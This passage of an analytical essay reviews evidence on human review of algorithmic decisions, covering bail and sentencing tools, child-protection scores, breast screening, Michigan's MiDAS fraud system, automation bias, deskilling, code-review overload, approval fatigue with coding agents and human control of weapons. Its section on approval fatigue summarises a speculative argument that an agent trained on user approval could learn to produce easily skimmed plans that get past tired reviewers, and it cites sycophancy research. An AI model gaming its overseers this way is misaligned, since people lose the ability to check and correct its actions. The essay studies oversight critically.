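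Some of the judges' departures from the tool also favored white defendants. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool changed racial disparities statewide, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' relative sentences. Disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores. Albright (2023) found something similar in Kentucky bail decisions. Judges differed in how far they followed lenient recommendations, and the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

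A recommendation can also change who takes the blame. Albright found that in marginal cases a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%, perhaps because judges who follow the algorithm are less likely to be blamed if the defendant reoffends. Virginia designed its tool for sex offenders only to permit longer sentences, but sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores gave judges political cover to be lenient. In both cases the algorithm may have protected the judge from blame, which is the reverse of what Elish describes.

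Results from other courts are more favourable to the tools. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study in which following the AI's recommendations reduced incarceration and reoffending, although judges appeared to misapply the advice when it came to race. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review the research and conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Even a tool that predicts well may do little good if judges often override it.

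### Child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers discuss new reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. For a random set of families, the team could also look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years. The score relied mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation. The trial included 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022.

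Children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries when the score was available, which is about 3 fewer admissions per 100 children. If the score had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower when the score was available, and chance would produce a gap at least that large slightly less than 5% of the time. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit in advance but not the method of combining them. The results are encouraging, but another county should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

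Teams with the score investigated high-scoring children no more often than teams without it, so they were not simply obeying it. But they chose better which families to investigate, because the children they turned away later came to less harm than those turned away by teams without the score. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. The teams' notes referred more often to siblings, custody and changes over time. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the new allegation meant given that history. Nearly all of the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty.

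The evidence on fairness is weaker. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income narrowed by about 50–80%, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Grimon and Mills explain that a highly significant result in earlier versions of the paper came from a software error. When teams couldn't see the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children at a rate 60 percentage points higher than other low-scoring children. The rates were similar when teams could see it. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

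The trial couldn't directly test whether the workers also improved on the algorithm, because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score. A clear report of sexual abuse must be investigated, for example, even if the family has no history. Grimon and Mills instead simulated a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the rule. Teams with the score did slightly better than the rule, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The rule would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm.

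Grimon and Mills's claim that the combination would outperform automation is therefore stronger than their evidence. The rule was also a weak comparison because it ignored the allegation. The county had deliberately left assessing the allegation to its workers, which may be why the combination worked well. A newer system that could read the caller's report might remove much of the workers' advantage.

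Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a similar tool, and a technical fault that showed hotline screeners some wrong scores allowed a more direct test of human review. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores that the tool should have shown. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Chouldechova (2022) called these departures "corrective overrides" and reported that decisions had otherwise moved closer to the tool's assessments after the county adopted it, so the screeners were not just ignoring the tool.

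This is some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch a failure nobody planned for, because it came from a real fault. The screeners formed their own view of each case from the call and the family's records, and a wrong score could conflict with that view. But the researchers treated the corrected score as the truth, so their result shows that screeners resisted wrong scores, not that children were safer. It also doesn't show whether screeners would notice less visible errors in the scores.

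### Advisers and recruiters

College advisers have a different kind of discretion, because they choose how to help a student and don't just accept or reject a prediction. In a trial at eleven institutions, some students received intensive advising, supported by an algorithm that flagged those at risk of dropping out. At Georgia State University, the graduation rate after six years was 7% higher for students who received the intensive advising. None of the other ten institutions saw significant benefits, so the algorithm and the advising protocol were evidently not enough on their own.

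Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, tried to find out what the advisers had contributed, using records of 5,269 meetings held by five advisers. The advisers marked what they had done on a list of 20 interventions, such as advising a student to correct a schedule or see an instructor. The researchers compared students who looked the same in the data available to an algorithm. If those who received a particular intervention later did better or worse than those who didn't, the adviser may have known something about them that the data left out. Five interventions showed such a difference, and they made up about two-thirds of all the interventions the advisers recorded. The advisers' comments referred to money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances.

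Passing the test doesn't prove that an intervention worked. An adviser might send students to career counselling because they seem ready to leave, and those students might then drop out more often. The link between counselling and dropping out would show that she had noticed something, even if the counselling was useless. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data of this kind can't establish expertise without an experiment. About one in 20 useless interventions would also pass by chance at the usual threshold. The study makes it likely that advisers used information the algorithm lacked, but not that using it raised the graduation rate.

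*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compares recruiters, an algorithm and the two together at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. The company's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable candidates. Since 2023 an AI system has offered them a list of candidates for each vacancy, which they can use before searching for themselves or ignore. The study covers 58,765 vacancies and about 1.35 million contacts with candidates.

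The fairness measure compares how often recruiters or the AI select equally qualified women and men. For example, if recruiters contact 10% of qualified women and 12% of qualified men, the ratio is 0.83. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the AI. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the AI's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates. The database hides names, photos and gender, so recruiters could not easily have balanced their lists by gender on purpose.

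But recruiters decided when to use the AI, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. If they tended to ignore it for jobs that few women apply for, the difference could come from the jobs rather than the AI. Jobindex also doesn't know whom employers hired, so the study can't show whether fairer lists led to fairer hiring or better matches. One of the two researchers works for Jobindex. The result is a reason to run an experiment that randomizes whether a recruiter sees the AI's list.

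### One reader fewer in breast screening

Researchers can also measure what a person adds by removing that person. In much of Europe, two radiologists independently read every screening mammogram. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each woman's images a risk score. One radiologist read the images if the score was low or moderate, and two did if it was high. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

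The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, yet its radiologists found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 under double reading. False alarms were almost equally common, at about 1.5% and 1.4%. But some of the additional cancers might have been slow-growing and never have caused harm. The latest results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, therefore concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI screening was not materially worse. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading.

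With the software in place, a second radiologist was no longer worth having for most women. This applies the pricing view to a real service by reserving the second reader for the cases most likely to benefit. But a radiologist still read every woman's images, so the trial didn't test removing the first reader. The AI group also had both fewer readers and marks on the images to guide them, and the marks might have improved the results even more if both readers had stayed. The trial hasn't yet shown whether AI screening saves lives.

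### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan prepared much less before removing people from a decision. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records, and could find someone guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case. It sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The agency then demanded repayment with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

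The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015 and later reviewed its work. Of the 40,195 findings the system had made by itself, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had played some part. These rates imply about 34,000 false accusations without human involvement and about 10,000 with it.

The error rate was about half as high in the cases staff reviewed, but a difference between the cases probably explains part of that gap. The agency didn't assign cases to staff at random, so the ones they reviewed may have been stronger to begin with. If they were no stronger, 85 of every 100 accusations that reached staff would have been false and 15 true. For only 44% of the remaining findings to be wrong, staff would have had to dismiss about 73 of the 85 false accusations while keeping all 15 true ones. That is 86% of the false accusations, which seems too high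 for people who still approved thousands of them.

Even so, a finding that is wrong 44% of the time should never lead to a penalty, whether or not an employee helped make it. Michigan's first mistake, like Detroit's with facial recognition, was to use the system at all. Michigan learned its error rate only after it had accused tens of thousands of people, whereas the Swedish trial tested the use of fewer readers before clinics relied on the change.

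### Information, habit and aims

The more promising departures from the algorithm relied on recent facts about the person that were missing from its data. Screeners had heard the call, advisers had talked to the student, and the better bail judges paid attention to addiction and mental illness. But access to such facts was not enough, since all the bail judges received the same kind of report and most used it badly.

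Harmful overrides tended to follow something vivid that was barely relevant to the case, such as an unfamiliar address or another defendant's crime. An organisation can check its own records for this. If overrides become more frequent after a shocking case, or vary by race among people with the same score, information the algorithm lacks is unlikely to be the reason.

Virginia's leniency towards the young was a consistent choice about what sentencing is for, so it was neither of these. A legislature that agreed with the judges could change the tool to give less weight to age, and judges would have less reason to override it. Huq made the same point about facts that matter to many people. Discretion is more useful for reasons that nobody could have listed beforehand, such as the particular trouble a student describes in a meeting.

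Officials also differ so much that their average behavior may describe none of them well. Working in teams might help, because colleagues can challenge one person's odd reasoning before it affects a family. The Colorado teams had to reach unanimous decisions, and the score seemed to reduce some disparities more in larger teams. Grimon and Mills caution that team size was not randomly assigned, and that they could not compare the teams with individuals deciding alone.

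### Assigning discretion at random

An agency could measure the value of overrides more directly by randomizing which ones take effect. Officials would see the algorithm's recommendation and record their own decision as usual. When the two differed, the agency would follow the official in a random half of cases and the algorithm in the other half. Because the two halves would otherwise be alike, any difference in their outcomes would come from the overrides.

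Randomising only the disagreements would also need fewer cases than comparing an office that allows overrides with one that forbids them. If officials override 18% of recommendations, as the bail judges did, it would need roughly a fifth as many cases in total for the same precision, because the other 82% add noise to the comparison without adding information.

To test whether judges improve on a bail algorithm, a court could release a random share of the defendants whom judges detain against the algorithm's advice. The court wouldn't have to jail anyone for the experiment, because only these defendants' outcomes are hidden. Some of those released might commit crimes, and a judge who had heard a defendant threaten a witness would reasonably refuse to take part. The court could let judges exempt such cases in writing, but judges' private information is most valuable in those cases, so a long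 list of exemptions would make judges look less useful than they are.

Courts could also use random assignment to test remedies. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching weaker judges to focus on the facts that better judges use, such as a defendant's financial resources. A court could train half of its judges, chosen at random, and see whether their overrides improve. It should compare the two groups as a whole, because a single judge's record would be too noisy to show whether the training had worked. It would also have to watch for less careful decisions, since officials who know that their decision may be cancelled at random have less reason to think hard about it.

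## Can a reviewer stay effective as the system improves?

A court that measured its judges' overrides this year could not rely on the result for long, because developers will improve the algorithm and the judges will change as they get used to it. Research on automation suggests that people get worse at catching a machine's errors as the errors become rarer. A reviewer who adds value to a new system may therefore stop adding value after a few upgrades, even if the job description stays the same.

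### Ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem among industrial plant operators in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, often the hardest ones, to operators, who also have to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, and an operator who has spent months watching a plant run itself has had little practice at running it. Because operators usually take over after something has gone wrong, they need more skill than they did before automation, even though they have lost some of it. The crew of Air France Flight 447 were in this position when the autopilot disconnected and they had to fly the aircraft manually.

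Bainbridge also noticed that the automated plants of her time depended on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would never have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

People seem to lose the skills they stop using. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that computers normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. This is worrying for human review, which is almost entirely thinking. A benefits official who approves each decision still reads files every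 day, but gets less practice from checking a proposed answer than from working one out.

### Rare errors and trusted machines

Attention is a separate problem from skill. Experiments on watch-keeping in the 1940s showed that people miss more signals after about half an hour, and later research found that they also miss more when signals are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) measured the effect of rarity among radiologists who read mammograms. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 images with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a single session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. A test session differs from a working day in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the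 whole gap.

If reviewers of AI systems behave similarly, a better system will make them less effective, but the final results may still improve. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and its reviewer misses 12% of them, so 12 get through. After an upgrade, the system makes 10 errors and the reviewer misses 30% of them, so only 3 get through. The reviewer now catches 7 errors instead of 88, and by the break-even rule, a small number of wrong overrides could cancel out that benefit.

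Automation bias makes the machine's errors harder to catch because the reviewer starts from the machine's answer. In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. They explained it largely by attention. People with several tasks look less often at whatever the machine seems to be handling, and sometimes look at contradictory evidence without taking it in. In one simulator study, an automated warning indicated an engine fire although the other instruments showed a normal engine. Nearly all the airline pilots who got the warning shut the engine down, and many later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared.

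Experience seems to offer some protection against an AI's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%. A hospital that relied on senior radiologists to catch the AI's errors would therefore catch more than one that relied on trainees, but it would still miss many.

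Warning reviewers that a system can be wrong does not reliably stop them from trusting its errors. Recchia and colleagues told their participants that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", yet researching online still made them more confident in its wrong answers.

### The colonoscopy studies

The best-known evidence that AI erodes a professional's own skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas that could become cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system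 was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the centres had AI and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had been in practice for almost 28 years on average.

The study did not assign doctors at random to use AI, so something else may have changed between autumn and winter. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, thinks the groups probably differed in other ways. She also points out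 that the study does not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera. Doctors look for growths during withdrawal and find fewer when they hurry.

The doctors may well have been hurrying. The study included 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including 734 with AI. If those numbers reflect a heavier workload, tiredness could have lowered detection without any loss of skill. It is also unclear how much the lower detection harmed patients. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, at almost the same rate in both periods, about 6 per 100 examinations, but these are rare enough that the study could have missed a moderate change.

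*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure does not require a laboratory to confirm what the growth was.

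| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on. Neither group was significantly better or worse after losing it than before getting it. The two studies can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Doctors who are used to the AI's marks may search the screen less actively, and an earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes travelled less when the system was on. The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a modest decline. Among its experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI could plausibly have been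 from 24% lower to 12% higher than before. In the Polish study, the odds were an estimated 31% lower, with a range from 11% to 47% lower.

A third study, led by Okumura, followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their unaided detection. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls the result reassuring. But the ordinary experience doctors gained over those three years could have hidden some loss of skill, as Pedersen and colleagues point out. *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and found only the Polish study. Deskilling from AI is therefore a plausible risk in medicine, but nobody has clearly demonstrated it.

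Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have overstated AI's benefit by comparing AI-assisted examinations with unaided ones by doctors who already used AI on other days. If the Polish result is causal, part of the apparent gain in such trials may have come from a decline in the doctors' unaided performance.

### More code than people can read

A reviewer may remain skilled and attentive but still have too much to check. The clearest measurements come from software companies, where a programmer submits a change as a "pull request" and a colleague normally reviews it before it is merged into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer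 within a year.

The company roughly met the goal in ten months. The average developer went from about 21 pull requests a month to 44, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of active developers also grew, so total volume rose 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, leaving each with about twice as many pull requests to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

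The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviews in which a person wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to the work:

| For every 100 pull requests before the goal | Before | April 2026 |
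|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers wrote comments on more code than before, but the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved most of the extra ones without comment. The amount of code that no person had looked at grew about ninefold.

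A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing to say. The quality measures also show no sudden harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and code authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps automated review caught what people used to catch, or reviewers had never caught much in the changes they approved silently. He et al. warn that their measures miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, any of which could take more than ten months to appear. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so other firms may see smaller changes.

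Public software projects show a similar pattern where automation is heaviest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. A person other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For the most automated contributors ("fleet operators"), the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, to below 30%. These contributors therefore already worked with less review than others before agents arrived.

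Other studies find that reviewers pay more attention to AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied received more comments on average than human ones, although those from all five were merged faster. Even at the company that He's team studied, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month. These results are compatible with the overall decline, because reviewers can look harder at AI-written code than at other code and still give each change less attention than they did before the volume rose.

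In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 13% used it to decide which pull requests deserved their attention. The study found no evidence that AI review removes the difficulty of rising volume. Interviews suggested that teams turn to AI review because they already have too much to read. AI review also creates the new task of checking whether the AI's comments are valid, which 89% of developers did.

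### Approval fatigue

People who supervise a coding agent while it works face many smaller decisions. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks permission by default before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93% of these requests. It also warned of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

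Like the Polish clerks' low refusal rate, this figure doesn't prove carelessness by itself. If only 1 request in 100 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. But users approve about 13 requests for each one they refuse, and some of those refusals are probably about taste, not safety. Radiologists miss cancers under the same conditions, when they rarely find anything wrong.

Another Anthropic report, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Many seem to move from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring and stepping in when needed (on the loop). That could be a sensible use of limited attention, since an interruption takes more thought than a click to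 approve. It is also riskier when an action takes effect before anyone can stop it. The figures don't show whether users interrupted the actions that mattered, and long-term users may differ from those who give up.

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Supervising an agent requires sustained attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the task.
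2. Long use of automated systems weakens all of these.
3. The user of an agent is usually also its supervisor, so using it makes the user a worse supervisor.
4. Developers may treat the user's approval as a sign of success when they train the next version.
5. The next version may then learn to produce plans that a tired person will approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim, which weakens supervision further.

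Good evidence supports parts of the second step. Older research on automation supports the claims about attention. In a recent study cited by Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence of lasting harm is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' accounts of their own boredom and an experiment that found less brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Less connectivity during an easier task does not show that people have lost an ability, and writing an essay with AI differs from supervising an agent.

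The third step extrapolates from studies of people who used automation to the newer job of supervising agents. Nobody has yet followed a group of agent supervisors for years and tested whether they get worse at the job. The last two steps are more speculative. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and support it mainly with research on sycophancy, which finds that people prefer and trust models that agree with them. This research makes the loop plausible, but they cite no agent whose training made it better at getting past tired reviewers.

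They also consider the objection that users will adapt, as people did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. Anthropic's data on interruptions give the objection some support, because experienced users apparently changed how they supervised and did not simply approve more requests, though the new way may not be better.

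### Keeping reviewers independent and alert

One remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's. In the kidney trial described earlier, which used this method, participants almost never abandoned a correct first answer because of a bad suggestion, but they also passed up about half of the suggestions that could have fixed their mistakes. Because judging first protects people from bad advice but makes them less likely to take good advice, it suits jobs where the reviewer's main purpose is to catch errors and the system still makes a fair number of them.

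A reviewer who must judge each case before seeing the system's answer also has to do the whole task, so the organisation loses most of the time the AI was supposed to save. People may also dislike working this way, as Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users prefer systems that let them rely too much on the machine. An organisation could require a first judgement only in a random tenth of cases, which would keep reviewers in practice and show how often they disagree with the system when they haven't seen its answer.

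When a system rarely makes errors, planting some gives reviewers more to find. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, but most failed. Short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback worked, and the benefit lasted into later periods when targets were rare. Planted errors might keep reviewers alert in a similar way, and counting how many are caught gives the reviewers' catch rate.

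In the laboratory, people were less willing to report targets when they were rare, though no less able to see them. A remedy that makes people more willing to report will also produce more false alarms, which for a reviewer means more wrong overrides. The organisation should therefore track wrong overrides as well as missed errors. Planted errors also take up working time, and someone must make sure that none of them takes effect. Measuring one person is slow, because a reviewer who handles 50 cases a day, one of them planted, needs 100 working days to see 100 planted errors. Tracking the results is also a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers who fear the results may start looking for planted errors instead of real ones.

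Practice without AI might remedy lost skill, but there is little evidence that it does. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, so if AI caused their decline, that much practice didn't prevent it. Practice on live cases can also harm the people involved. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in about 8 more of every 100 patients with AI than before they had it, so switching it off for training would mean missing some polyps. Simulators and old cases with known answers avoid this harm, though staff need paid time to work through them.

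### Giving reviewers less to review

These remedies won't help a reviewer who has no time to think. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades.

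In *The Supervision Paradox*, a theoretical paper that has not been peer reviewed, Naito (2026) proposes hard daily limits on caseload wherever errors have severe consequences and no mechanical test can establish what is correct. Naito argues that AI output can grow without limit while a person's capacity to check it cannot, so review eventually becomes a formality unless someone limits the output. Naito also worries that people who read a lot of AI output come to regard its style as normal and stop noticing what is wrong with it. Caps would not solve that, so Naito also proposes rotating people between types of task.

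Naito offers no data on whether caps work. To return to the earlier load per reviewer, the company in He's study would have needed twice as many reviewers or half as many pull requests. Halving the pull requests would have given up about three-quarters of their increase. A cap also has to limit how many changes take effect, because if the company had capped only the reviews, the excess pull requests would have gone through unread.

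Naito would forbid approving cases in batches, while Mitchell and colleagues recommend having an agent finish a unit of work and then show all its changes together. The two recommendations address different risks. A reviewer can judge ten edits that fix one bug more easily together than one at a time. Grouping doesn't make ten unrelated benefit claims easier to judge, and a reviewer who can approve them all with one click could easily do so without reading any.

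Another way to reduce the load is to send people only the cases that are uncertain or hard to undo, as in learning to defer. This also makes errors more common in the cases they see. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 proposed actions are harmful, and a person who reviews all of them stops 4. Now suppose the system sends that person only 100 actions, including 8 of the harmful ones, and their catch rate rises to 70% because they have fewer, riskier actions to review. They would stop 5.6 harmful actions on average while reviewing a tenth as many actions. If the 100 included only 5 of the harmful actions, they would stop 3.5 on average at the same catch rate, fewer than when they reviewed everything.

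If reviewers see only the cases the system is unsure about, nobody sees the errors it is confident about. Selecting cases by how hard an action is to reverse helps, because it doesn't depend on the system's confidence. An agent could edit a draft freely but would need approval to delete a database or send money. A reviewer who sees only difficult cases may also forget what an ordinary one looks like, and will have a more tiring day. Bainbridge's complaint about leaving people only the hardest work applies here too, so reviewers should still get a few routine cases.

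Reviewers can check a random sample of outputs to look for patterns of error instead of trying to stop each one. If a fault affects 1% of outputs, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example, but the chance falls to 3% if the fault affects 1 output in 10,000. The main drawback is that the harm happens before the review, as in Michigan, where the agency reviewed its fraud findings only after it had penalised the people concerned. Sampling works best for errors that an organisation can correct afterwards, and it needs staff who can still tell a good output from a bad one.

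### Is the decline inherent?

Part of the decline is unavoidable because a better system leaves fewer errors to catch. If a system errs once in 1,000 outputs, a reviewer who reads 100 a day will see an error about once every two weeks. If they catch 40% of errors, they will correct one about every five weeks. Better interfaces or training cannot raise that above one every two weeks, and the reviewer must still be paid and will still override some correct outputs. As a system improves, the case for reading everything therefore depends increasingly on the few errors that would be disastrous.

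The loss of attention seems to be at least partly a matter of design. Practice in the laboratory restored people's willingness to report rare targets, so rarity does not have to make a reviewer careless, although the practice takes time and leads to false alarms. The overload is a management choice. The company in He's study had a numerical target for how much code its engineers produced, and it measured output by counting merged pull requests, which could not show that people were examining less of the code.

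It is still unclear whether doctors lose skill when they use AI, and short studies will not settle the question. A hospital group could introduce AI at different sites on random dates over two years, to separate its effect from seasonal and other general changes. Within each site, it could randomly assign some doctors to use AI for every patient and others to work without it one day a week. Every six months, all the doctors would read the same kind of test cases without AI. Towards the end, some would stop using AI for three months before a final test. To detect a fall in real colonoscopies as large as the one in the Polish study, each group would need more than 800 examinations done without AI, and probably many more because each doctor's results tend to be alike.

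If doctors' unaided skill fell and then recovered during the three months without AI, regular breaks might be enough to protect it. If it fell only among doctors who always used AI, it would be reasonable to have doctors work unaided one day a week. If it fell in both groups and did not recover, hospitals could not count on current doctors to catch the errors of future systems, and doctors who trained with AI from the start might never acquire the skill.

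## Human control over weapons

An officer who approves an air strike inattentively may kill the wrong person. That mistake cannot be corrected later, whereas a doctor who misses a growth may find it at the next examination. Governments, soldiers and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about what a person must know and do for their approval of an attack to count as control over it.

### Meaningful human control

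In March 2013 a British defence minister promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, asked what the promise covered. In one sense, a person controls a weapon just by switching it on, or by writing the description of its targets months before it flies. In a paper that April, the group called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks".

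Article 36 wanted the phrase "meaningful human control" to exclude more than machines that kill with no human involvement. Someone who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is in the loop, but Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes wrote in a 2016 briefing paper that this person is not in control in any substantive sense. They thought real control requires predictable and reliable technology, accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings, enough time to judge and intervene, and someone who is accountable for the result. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later proposed more exact conditions, called tracking and tracing, which also apply outside war.

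The words "individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful", because under the laws of war one attack can involve many shots at several targets. If a commander could count a week of patrols by a hundred drones as a single attack, one decision at the start of the week would be enough control for every strike the drones made.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The US Department of Defense had chosen different words five months earlier. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government explained in a 2018 paper that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. Judgement over the use of force can consist of broader decisions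 about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require controlling it by hand.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any enemy air-defence radar it finds in a certain area in the next two hours. Engineers have tested the drone on that type of radar, and no civilian airport nearby uses one. The American wording can allow this, although nobody knows in advance which radar the drone will hit. Such uncertainty about what a weapon will strike, and when and where, is typical of autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Article 36's wording might also allow the flight if the area is small and the commander knows what is in it. A month-long search of a whole province would be much harder to defend as meaningful control.

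The directive requires a weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else to stop or get the operator's input before continuing. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this if the military need is urgent. But the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

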